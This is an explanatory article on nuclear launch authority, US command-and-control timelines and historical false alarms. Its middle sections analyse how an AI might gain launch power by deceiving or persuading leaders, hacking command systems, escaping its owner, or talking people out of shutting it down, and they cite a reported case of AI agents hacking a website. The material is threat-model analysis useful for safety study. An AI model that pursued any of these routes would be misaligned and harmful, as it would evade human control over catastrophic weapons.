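# Nuclear launch authority and how command systems can fail through human error or AI

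## How a nuclear launch order is given

Nuclear launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states possess them: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. As far as outsiders can tell, each state gives this right to one leader or a small group around that leader. In the United States, the president alone holds it, an arrangement called sole authority. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's consent, and no general or member of Congress can overrule the order.

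A leader relies on other people and machines to launch a missile. Sensors have to detect an attack, officers have to judge whether it is real, the leader's decision has to reach silos, submarines and bombers, and crews there have to recognise the order as genuine and carry it out. The people, equipment, procedures and networks that do this make up nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The United States has published far more about its system than any other nuclear state, so its procedure is the one outsiders can reconstruct minute by minute.

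### The always/never dilemma

American nuclear weapons must always fire when the president orders it, whatever the conditions, and must never fire or detonate by accident or without that order. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) treats these two demands as the basic requirement for the whole system. The political scientist Peter Feaver called them the always/never dilemma, because meeting one makes the other harder to meet. A lock that opens only with a code from headquarters stops a rogue crew from firing, but it also stops a loyal crew if an attack has destroyed headquarters. A missile that can launch within minutes is hard to destroy on the ground, but it can also be launched within minutes on a mistaken order.

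Nuclear states differ in how they balance "always" being able to launch when ordered against "never" launching without authorisation. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), which compares all nine, observes that states leaning towards "always" tend to accept looser controls. A common way to ease the dilemma is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together to complete a critical step. The rule works because the president can order a launch but has no physical means of carrying it out, and the missile crew that has the means has no authority to order one.

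### What the system consists of

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, lists five functions of the nuclear command system: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, sending orders to the forces, and managing the forces (assigning, training and maintaining them). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space share this work.

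The chain begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines, and large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, which track missiles in mid-flight. These sensors send their data to command centres. The most important are the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and the operations centre of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in Nebraska that runs the nuclear forces. In case an attack destroys both, the Air Force keeps an E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 with a command post, ready to take off within minutes. Another aircraft, the E-6B, relays orders to submarines and can itself launch the land-based missiles if their control centres are destroyed.

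Telephone lines, undersea cables, radio and satellites connect all this. The Department of Defense expects some of these links to keep working through the effects of nuclear explosions and others to fail for minutes or hours. For the worst case, it maintains what planners call the "thin line", a small set of connections meant to survive if routine ones fail.

The US nuclear command system began in the 1950s with a line of Arctic radars to detect Soviet bombers. It grew by additions, and Cortino and Murphy describe the result as a patchwork. The United States is now replacing much of it, at a cost that the Congressional Budget Office estimated at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Anthony Cotton said while he commanded STRATCOM that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions and would keep a human "in the loop".

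### From detection to launch

Much of a nuclear launch order is decided long before any crisis. The president issues written guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior military adviser, turn it into more detailed instructions. Planners then match weapons to targets, and lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The result is a menu of ready-made strikes called the Black Book, which a military aide carries in a briefcase, the "football", wherever the president goes. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists based partly on interviews with former officials, reports that planners simplified the menu after President Carter complained that he could not use it quickly.

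*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest public timetable for what follows. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile, became a leading critic of plans to fire on warning. His timetable is an informed but unofficial reconstruction. It assumes a large Russian missile attack and counts minutes from the Russian launch.

In minute 1, a satellite detects the hot exhaust of the Russian rockets while they are still climbing and immediately sends the data to STRATCOM, the Pentagon and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado.

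By minute 4, warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. They consider sensor data, intelligence and world politics, and the NORAD commander makes the final judgement. Procedure calls for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack.

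The best safeguard against a false alarm is confirmation by ground radar, but in Blair's timetable the radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15. By then the president has already heard the first briefing and is partway through the time for deciding. Knight-Boyle warns that a president under such pressure might decide before the radar data arrives.

**Emergency conference, minutes 4 to 10.** If confidence is medium or high, the president joins a call with whichever senior advisers the command centre can reach. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that in most situations officers consult upwards in stages and bring in the president last, but that in a massive surprise attack they would probably bring in the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander then describes the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends an option. Blair allows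 about a minute for this. He says advisers sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join mostly listen unless the president asks them something.

**Choice of option, minutes 10 to 17.** Once the president wants to discuss strikes, the call becomes a formal decision conference run by a senior duty officer at the Pentagon command centre. The president can pick a plan from the Black Book, ask for a new one, or wait. STRATCOM can put together a small new strike fairly quickly, but a large one with new objectives would take longer than the incoming missiles' flight. In practice, a president who wants to answer a large attack before it lands therefore chooses a plan from the Black Book.

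At minute 17, the president tells the command centre which option to execute. To confirm the president's identity, the officer there gives a challenge code, and the president replies with the matching characters from a personal code card.

In minutes 18 to 20, the command centre turns the decision into an encrypted Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters and broadcasts it to the forces. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. STRATCOM retransmits it. Blair writes that he knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one.

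In minutes 20 to 22, crews take sealed cards from their safes and compare the codes on them with those in the message. Missile crews then load the plan, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the keys of two crews are enough to launch them, even if the other three crews refuse.

The land-based missiles leave their silos between about minutes 22 and 27. By the same estimate, the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30, so the last American missile leaves its silo at most about three minutes before they land. Submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, each launching one missile every 15 seconds. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

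All of this assumes that the military has alerted the president to an attack. The president can also contact the military and order a strike when no attack is under way. The same officers would authenticate and transmit that order, but with no warheads in the air, they would have time to ask questions. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know why the president was raising the subject at all.

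### How little time is left

A missile launched from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service paper *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces*. One launched from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. For the president to retaliate before the warheads land, every step above has to happen within the flight time.

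Blair's timetable leaves the president seven minutes to deliberate, including the radar update and any conversation with advisers. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put the figure at under 10 minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates two or three minutes at best. The estimates differ largely because each source expects the assessment to take a different amount of time, and the longer officers spend confirming the warning, the less time the president has. Lewis, in an essay on presidential decision time, starts instead with the launch process, which he says takes two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarines. That leaves at most 28 minutes for warning and decision together for land-based missiles, and 18 for submarines.

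This timetable does not work for an attack from a nearby submarine, whose warheads could arrive at minute 15. In Blair's sequence, the first American launch comes about five minutes after the president's decision. To launch before the warheads arrive, the president would have to decide by minute 10, just as the first briefing ends.

These figures describe one case, which is not the most likely. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object to the usual account of a fast, direct path from warning to launch. They expect officials to move back and forth between working out what has happened and deciding what to do, and they stress that the president can always decline to use nuclear weapons or wait for more information. They think a president is more likely to face a nuclear decision after an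 enemy has used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, with hours or days to respond. But they accept that a massive strike on the silos would leave only "a limited number of minutes", and the launch procedure has to work in that case too.

### What the codes do

Contrary to popular accounts, the president has no red button for launching nuclear weapons, and the president's codes do not launch them either.

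A launch order involves two kinds of code that are easily confused. An authenticating code proves that the order comes from someone entitled to give it. An enabling code unlocks a missile or warhead, for instance through a permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon. The president carries only an authenticating code, known as the Gold Code, printed on a plastic card nicknamed the "biscuit". The National Security Agency reportedly renews the code every day. Enabling codes are held further down the chain of command. According to Lewis and Tertrais, they are on sealed cards at STRATCOM and with the units, and the command centre includes them in the order it sends.

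The football does not fire anything either. Sources disagree about whether it holds a telephone. Knight-Boyle says it contains secure communications equipment, while Lewis and Tertrais say it stores the strike options and that the president's secure phone is a separate system. In 1997, President Clinton described the arrangement to his Russian counterpart, Boris Yeltsin, as codes and a secure phone.

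Clinton also reportedly lost his card for months, and after President Reagan was shot in 1981, the FBI recovered his card from a hospital bin. Such losses were more likely to cause a failure on the "always" side of the dilemma, with the president unable to prove who he was in a real attack, than an unauthorised launch. A thief with the card would still have had to reach the command centre over a secure line and pass as the president to officers who weren't expecting a call.

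### Why the procedure is built for speed

Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the American system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." It was designed this way because of what each side in the Cold War feared from the other.

Launch on warning means firing after sensors indicate an attack but before the first warhead lands. Officials often prefer the term "launch under attack". The option matters mainly for land-based missiles, because silos cannot move and their locations are known, whereas bombers can take off and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, notes that the end of the Cold War did not change the alert status of the Minuteman force.

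A second strike is retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate has no need to hurry, and submarines give the United States something close to that assurance. In Blair's timetable, the submarines start firing several minutes after Russian warheads begin exploding on American soil. Chambers and colleagues argue that this ability to retaliate would leave a president under little pressure to launch the silo missiles early, and they note that administrations of both parties have had a policy of not depending on launch on warning.

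Submarines still need an order to launch a second strike, so decapitation could prevent one even if every submarine survives. Decapitation is an attack meant to kill the leaders, or cut their links to the forces, before they can give the order. It may come with very little notice. Blair expects that American sensors would probably fail to detect cruise missiles from Russian submarines off the coast at any point in their flight. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time, and a president who doubted that the command system would survive might order a strike while it still worked.

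Fear that an attack could kill leaders or cut their communications before they order a response pushes states towards fast procedures controlled by few people. If the law requires more people to consent, an attacker can block an order by killing or cutting off any one of them, and longer consultation gives communication links more time to fail. The same fear has led governments to arrange for orders that do not depend on the leader's survival. The United States gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons between 1957 and 1968, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to pass on a retaliation order if its leadership was destroyed. A less drastic approach is to make the leadership harder to kill, with airborne command posts, a legal line of succession, and a cabinet member who stays away when the rest of the government gathers.

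Critics and defenders of launch on warning disagree mainly about how a president would use the minutes available. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue in *The Button*, quoted by Knight-Boyle, that American policy pushes the president towards launching. Defenders, as the Congressional Research Service summarises them, reply that the president may always wait, that nobody would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence. The defenders are right that nothing compels a launch, but how safe it is to wait depends on how reliably the president could still reach the submarines. Their case is therefore only as strong as NC3's ability to keep working after the first explosions, which Cortino and Murphy note that experts frequently question.

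### Who can give the order in each state

The table separates what governments have made public from what outside analysts infer. The entries for the first three states follow Lewis and Tertrais. The other entries cite the law or statement they are based on, where one exists.

| State | Who can order use | Publicly documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President alone | Defense Department reports to Congress confirm sole authority | Whether the order passes through the defence secretary, who in any case has no veto |
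| Russia | President | The 2014 military doctrine reserves the decision to the president | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff may also have to take part |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Official texts allow only the prime minister to authorise use | The prime minister would consult senior ministers if time allowed |
| France | President | The defence code has the chief of the defence staff carry out the president's order | How the order would travel in a crisis |
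| China | Top party leadership, through the Central Military Commission | The constitution puts the commission in command of the armed forces, under its chairman | The chairman would decide, perhaps with the party's highest committee |
| India | Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority | A 2003 government statement makes the council, with the prime minister in the chair, the only body that can authorise use | Whether the prime minister could act alone in an emergency |
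| Pakistan | National Command Authority | A 2010 law puts the prime minister in the chair | The army's influence exceeds its formal share of the votes |
| Israel | Probably the prime minister | Nothing: Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | The defence minister would probably have to agree |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | A 2022 law gives the head of the State Affairs Commission all decisive powers over nuclear weapons | How the order would reach the forces |

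Even when the public rule for ordering a launch is clear, how it works in practice may not be. The Russian president has a briefcase called the Cheget, which is a communication device, unlike the American nuclear football. The defence minister also has one, and the chief of the General Staff probably does too. The three prepare the permission to launch together, while the General Staff holds the codes that go out to the forces. Lewis and Tertrais leave open whether the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff could block the president by withholding his part.

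India and Pakistan have both placed the formal decision to launch in a committee, although missiles between them would arrive within minutes. This counts against the view that short flight times force a state to rely on one person. India's declared policy is to retaliate only after a nuclear attack, which partly explains the arrangement, because a government that plans to wait until it has been hit does not need its committee to meet while the missiles are in the air.

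## Why launch authority gives power that intelligence alone does not

Officers at NORAD and STRATCOM usually know far more than the president about missiles, radar and the enemy, but none of them has the right to order a strike. Some writers on AI see the same pattern in politics and business. They argue that people are too quick to assume the most intelligent system will be the most powerful. In their view, power depends largely on what others let a person or system control.

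### The argument and who makes it

Applied to nuclear weapons, the argument runs like this:

1. What an actor can bring about depends on what it controls as well as on how well it reasons.
2. Launch authority turns one short message into mass destruction.
3. Reasoning well does not confer that authority, and holding it does not require exceptional reasoning.
4. So a mediocre mind with launch authority can do more damage than a brilliant one without it.

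The idea that control matters separately from reasoning has several defenders among writers on AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, split "intelligence" into capability and power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is very advanced. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break power down further and write it as a function:

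P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c is cognitive capability, a is autonomy, r is access to resources, d is delegated authority, k is coordination with other people and systems, and η is the surrounding institutions and controls. They leave F unspecified, so no one can use the formula to calculate how much authority makes up for a lack of capability. But a benchmark score measures only c, and they conclude that a system with limited abilities can still matter a great deal if it has a critical role.

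Launch authority is an extreme value of d because missile crews can act on the president's order within minutes. American doctrine, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, defines nuclear command as the president's "exercise of authority and direction" over nuclear operations, a definition that does not mention skill.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that intelligence and power are different things. When asked what intelligence is, he had answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner pointed out that this definition would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel decided that he had defined power by mistake. He writes that presidents are powerful because their authority comes from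 a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Richard Trevithick, by contrast, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor.

Patel is writing about economic competition, not missiles, and his claim is narrower than some readers assume. He accepts that an AI could seek power, but he argues that developers make current systems smarter by training them on tasks such as coding, and that skill at such tasks is only weakly connected to power.

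*Intelligence as privilege escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls an office-holder's power "keyholder" power. A rich man's signature and passwords can move money only because banks have set up their systems to respond to them. Likewise, a president's code card matters only because thousands of people and machines are ready to respond to it.

### Could a superior intelligence do without authority?

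Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the classic reply. He argues that people who say intelligence is no match for a gun overlook the fact that intelligence produced guns. Humans began with soft fingers and no claws, and ended up with steel, money and nuclear weapons. On this view, authority over an arsenal is also a product of intelligence, and a greater intelligence could produce something more powerful.

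Intelligence explains the power of the human species much better than it explains the power of individuals. Physicists invented the atomic bomb but had almost no say over its use. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly announced surrender terms. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

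In a reply to Patel, a reader argues that an advanced AI would be more like humanity among the other animals than like Szilard. People need each other's trust because their abilities and aims differ. Thousands of near-identical copies of one AI could share a goal, and might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. They could work together without having to win each other's trust. This weakens Patel's comparison with human leaders, but the copies would still start outside the nuclear command system and would have to get into it or bypass it.

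*Intelligence as privilege escalation* treats intelligence as a general ability to gain access rights that nobody granted, which is what privilege escalation means in computing. It suggests that a sufficiently superior AI could make an enormous jump in power, but expresses doubt that any individual has made such a rapid jump since humans first built societies around ownership and permission. World leaders know from experience how much their position matters, so they may underrate what a far greater intelligence could do, while self-taught outsiders may overrate it.

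An AI might also not need nuclear weapons. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the most important strategic question about artificial general intelligence (AI at least as able as people at most cognitive work) is whether it would break nuclear deterrence. That would happen if one state's AI could disable another's arsenal. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers it possible that a still more capable AI would yield a "wonder weapon" able to defeat cyber defences and shut down enemy command systems. Orders from the holder of launch authority would then no longer reach anyone.

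Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list ways an AI might overcome a state's nuclear deterrent. It might find submarines and mobile launchers so that its owner could destroy them, or design a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also note that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks the defending state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

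A second doubt is whether a small lead in AI would be enough to dominate every rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI improving through numbered levels. People who expect the leader to dominate seem to assume that some level N defeats any rival at level N−1, but it may take something like level 30 against level 15. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model, copy its abilities by querying it, or sabotage the data centres where it runs. States with strong reasons to fear defeat would have strong reasons to try all of this. The argument applies to contests between states and is less reassuring about an AI that escapes its owner's control, because rivals who caught up by stealing the model might lose control of it too.

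No one has shown that an AI could make a large nuclear arsenal useless, though no one can rule this out for future systems. Until an AI does this, anyone who wants to use or neutralise the weapons has to deal with the people and machines that control them. Two cases from the end of the Soviet Union show how much depends on the people.

### Three briefcases and a failed coup

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday house at Foros in Crimea and cut his telephone lines. This also disconnected the Cheget, his nuclear briefcase. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the officers who looked after it lost contact with Moscow. They later flew back to Moscow with the briefcase.

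Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, had the second briefcase and was one of the plotters. Mikhail Moiseev had the third as chief of the General Staff, which also held the codes for the forces. For about three days, the plotters and the officers under them had all three briefcases, while the lawful president had no link to the weapons.

Nuclear weapons did not help the Soviet coup plotters of August 1991 against Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who was in the parliament building in Moscow with a crowd of supporters around it. The plotters could hardly threaten to destroy the city they were trying to govern. They needed soldiers to storm the building, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused. On 21 August, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

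It remains unclear whether the plotters could have launched nuclear weapons. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the air force, opposed the coup. By some later accounts, he and the heads of the rocket forces and the navy agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters. If so, Yazov and his allies had the equipment, and perhaps valid codes, but these commanders would not have carried out a launch order.

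A stolen launch code would give a thief little power, because officers and crews would still have to carry out the order. The code is evidence that the order is genuine, but officers may have better evidence that it is not, such as news that the president is under arrest.

This protection is uneven because the officers who speak to the president can judge the voice and the circumstances, while a crew in an underground control centre sees only a coded message. Someone who inserted a properly coded message further down the chain would face far fewer people able to question it, so break-ins to the communications network are a separate danger from stolen cards. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons (2025)*, in the *Texas National Security Review*, states as a first principle that people remain the most essential element of nuclear command. The coup supports that principle, though some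 of those people are much better placed to doubt an order than others.

### What Ukraine got for its inherited warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. In *The Trilateral Process* (2011), Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who worked on the negotiations that followed, counts about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. Ukraine also had thousands of shorter-range weapons, which Russia had removed by May 1992.

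After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had nuclear warheads on its soil, and many of the officers guarding them swore loyalty to the new state, but Moscow had the codes and the command network. Under an agreement among the former Soviet republics, the Russian president needed the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to use the weapons. This gave Ukraine a formal veto but no means of launching them.

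Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) distinguishes physical possession of nuclear weapons from operational control and examines how Ukrainian officials argued about the difference. Ukraine could have tried to build its own command system and replace the locks, but that would have taken time and money during an economic collapse, and Russia and the United States were both determined to prevent it.

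Even so, Ukraine was able to bargain with the weapons. In January 1994, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed a statement in which Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. In return, it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, starting with fuel made from 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and at least $175 million in American help with dismantling. In the Budapest Memorandum that December, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left in 1996.

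Ukraine had leverage because it could refuse to hand over the weapons and might one day learn to use them. That leverage won it fuel, money and written assurances, but not an alliance or a promise to fight on its behalf. Russia broke its assurance when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again with the full invasion of 2022. Ukraine could not fire the warheads, so keeping them, as some people now think it should have, would have given it a working deterrent only if it had first gained control of them.

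Ukraine had no authority to launch the nuclear weapons on its territory, but they still gave it bargaining power because others feared it might gain control of them with more time. An AI or a group with access to part of a command system might have similar bargaining power before it could launch anything.

### What nuclear threats have achieved

Launch authority gives the power to destroy, but political scientists disagree about how far it also gives the power to make others obey. They distinguish between deterrent threats, which are meant to stop an opponent from doing something, and compellent threats, which are meant to force a change, such as withdrawing troops or handing over territory.

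In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met all the demands without the threatener having to use significant force. Nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time and non-nuclear states about 32%. After accounting for other differences, such as military strength, they still found no sign that having nuclear weapons helped.

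The 12-point gap does not prove that nuclear weapons make threats fail. The non-nuclear group includes every threat before 1945, among them Nazi Germany's demands on much weaker neighbours. A government that fears a nuclear state may also give way before anyone makes an explicit threat, so that only the stubborn cases enter the data. But the data show no advantage for nuclear states, and they should show some if nuclear weapons were a general-purpose tool of coercion.

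Matthew Kroenig reached a different result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), where he studied only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He drew 26 pairs of opponents from 20 crises, or 52 observations with each state in a pair counted separately. The state with more warheads got its way in 14 of the 26 cases (54%), compared with 4 (15%) for the state with fewer.

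These findings conflict less than they appear to. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states that have nuclear weapons with states that do not, and count only demands to change the status quo. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, and his successes include states that kept what they had. His sample is also small, and each pair of states appears twice, once from each side, so the entries are not independent. In many of the crises, the superior side was the United States, which had other advantages. His result is suggestive evidence about confrontations between nuclear powers, but little evidence about whether an arsenal helps a state make demands of states without nuclear weapons.

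Demands backed by nuclear threats often fail against a nuclear-armed opponent. If the opponent refuses, and carrying out the threat would bring retaliation far worse than losing the dispute, a sensible leader backs down. The opponent knows this in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling saw a way around this problem, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader can let a crisis grow so dangerous that nuclear war might start without anyone choosing it, and so does not need to promise to start one.

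A simple calculation shows the limits of this. If p is the risk of war, and the target loses C by conceding and D in a war, it should concede when p × D is greater than C. The threatener gains G if it wins and loses E in a war, so it should continue only while p × E is less than G. The threat can work only if some level of risk satisfies both conditions, which means C/D must be smaller than G/E. When each side can destroy the other, D and E are about equal, so G must be greater than C, meaning the threatener must want the prize more than the target wants to keep it. States usually care more about holding their own territory than others do about taking it. In this model, a superior arsenal helps if it makes E smaller than D, which is close to Kroenig's argument.

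Real leaders don't calculate like this, and they disagree about p. One survey experiment suggests that an automated launch system would make a threat more believable because the leader would be less able to back down.

A state without nuclear weapons cannot retaliate in kind, but a nuclear power has other reasons not to strike it. In 1982, Britain demanded that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands. Argentina stayed, evidently not expecting Britain to use a nuclear weapon over the islands, and Britain had to send a fleet. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is typical. A nuclear strike would outrage other states and might ruin what is in dispute, and a nuclear power can often get what it wants with conventional forces.

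Launch authority therefore gives more power than intelligence only for some purposes. A leader who has it can destroy more in an hour than any unarmed person, however intelligent, and can make other states very reluctant to attack, but cannot count on getting much else by threatening to use the weapons. Someone who wanted destruction, or did not care about retaliation, would face fewer of these limits, so it matters how an outsider might gain control.

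### From intelligence to control

Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system can have influence beyond its formal authority. It can act on permission that people have given it, gain access without permission, deceive the people who decide, or persuade them with honest argument. Deception and honest argument are separate routes because different safeguards apply to each.

**Deceiving those in authority.** A president who receives false information may give a genuine launch order for a bad reason. The codes would match and the officers would correctly recognise the president's voice, because authentication verifies who gave the order, not whether the reason for it was true. People can also be deceived without a scheming AI. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) illustrates this with a recent case of false AI intelligence in the US military.

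An adviser can change a leader's mind without saying anything false, by choosing what to stress. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could talk people out of switching it off, and they cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Swaying a nuclear decision is harder than most persuasion because the adviser would need access to a leader who may have only minutes, and would compete with officers the leader already knows.

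Rendall and colleagues also expect that an AI might hack critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. As evidence that AI systems already break rules knowingly, they cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that AI agents will break into systems under some conditions, but a commercial website is a much easier target than a nuclear command network.

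AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* considers it unlikely that leaders will give AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so an elected leader who proposed letting it decide on nuclear war might soon be out of office. Authoritarian leaders also have reason to refuse, because they dislike sharing power. The article cites China's rule that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Lewis and Tertrais describe Chinese practice less definitively.

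Rendall and colleagues are less sure, citing the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent and suspecting that automation might appeal to a weaker state that was losing ground. A leader who fears a decapitation strike may trust a machine to retaliate but not trust any deputy to do so. Authority can also shift to a machine without any announcement. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that human approval offers little protection, whatever the rules say, if the person lacks the time, information or practical ability to refuse a recommendation.

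An AI system could gain the power to launch through deception, persuasion, a break-in or authority that a government gives it. Greater intelligence would help with the first three but matters less for the fourth, since governments may delegate to a fairly ordinary system because it is fast, cheap or loyal. The argument that intelligence without authority gives little power holds only while all four routes stay difficult. A rule that a human must approve every launch does not stop deception or persuasion, because both work through the human who approves.

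### When nobody is left to refuse

In the Moscow coup, people at several levels could decline to act. Stefan Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that automation could remove such people from armed forces in general, so that whoever controlled the top would control everything below it.

When a general orders forces to take an island, people at each level of command break the order into smaller ones and pass them down, first to fleets, then to ships, then to the person steering each ship. The system works because subordinates obey. It is also safer because they retain a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal, so a mistaken or criminal order may stop partway.

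Machines that always obey would remove the chance that a subordinate hesitates. Torges sees the beginnings of this in the US Air Force's plans for a crewed aircraft to direct several autonomous drones instead of human wingmen, who could have hesitated. In the next stage, the human directs only a lead drone, which receives a broad task, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divides the work among a swarm. Armed forces could in principle repeat this at higher levels until one person commands a wholly automated force.

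The danger grows well before that point. Torges argues that the risk depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force, because a handful is easier to compromise than a thousand. He warns that a foreign enemy could hack a controlling system, an insider could use it to stage a coup, and the AI systems themselves could make catastrophic errors or pursue aims their owners never intended.

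Torges expects an automated force to emerge as a by-product of the search for cheaper and more capable forces. Machines do not tire, and a state whose rival automates may feel compelled to follow. He assumes that the machines replacing people would obey perfectly, which is the extreme case. Designers could in principle give a machine grounds for refusing orders, but they would then have to trust its judgement about when to refuse.

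Torges looks to nuclear command for remedies because nuclear states have long had to manage overwhelming force in very few hands. He groups their safeguards into three kinds:

| Safeguard | What it is meant to ensure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Cryptographic authentication, and protection of the systems that carry orders |
| Containment | One compromised part causes only partial damage | Limits on how much of the force any one part can reach, and no single weakness common to all |
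| Soundness of command | Someone checks the orders from the top | Consent from more than one party, or refusal lower down on narrow grounds such as illegality |

Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment, because both protect their control from hackers and faulty systems. But soundness of command limits the commanders themselves, and they usually have to agree to it, so Torges expects resistance.

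In the American nuclear launch procedure, authentication codes guard against false orders, and a rogue missile crew can reach only the missiles of its own squadron. But the president needs nobody's consent to order a launch. The remaining check is that an officer may refuse an illegal order, and this check is weaker among missile crews, because two crews can launch a squadron's missiles even if the rest refuse. An army that copied nuclear practice would therefore have good protection against outsiders and very little against its own commander. In an automated force, the commander could remove the remaining protection without dismissing any officers, by giving the orders to machines that have no way to refuse.

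## False warnings of attack and how people caught them

Warning systems have repeatedly reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Officers dismissed nearly all the false alarms within minutes, but a few lasted long enough for bomber crews to start their engines and, reportedly, for a Russian president to open his nuclear briefcase. Declassified records make the American cases fairly easy to follow, but historians depend mostly on participants' later accounts for the Soviet and Russian ones.

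### How common lesser alarms were

Around 1980, American officers dealt with a suspicious signal in up to three conference calls, each with more senior people than the last. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the sequence. In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared what their screens and sensors showed. The posts were NORAD, the Pentagon, its back-up centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and began steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever called one when the two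 senators reported in October 1980.

Most of the calls were routine. Infrared satellites detect heat from sources other than rockets, and making them less sensitive would risk missing a real missile. In 1979, officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980, the figures were 2,159 and 69. Over those 18 months, four alarms reached the second level, the threat assessment conference.

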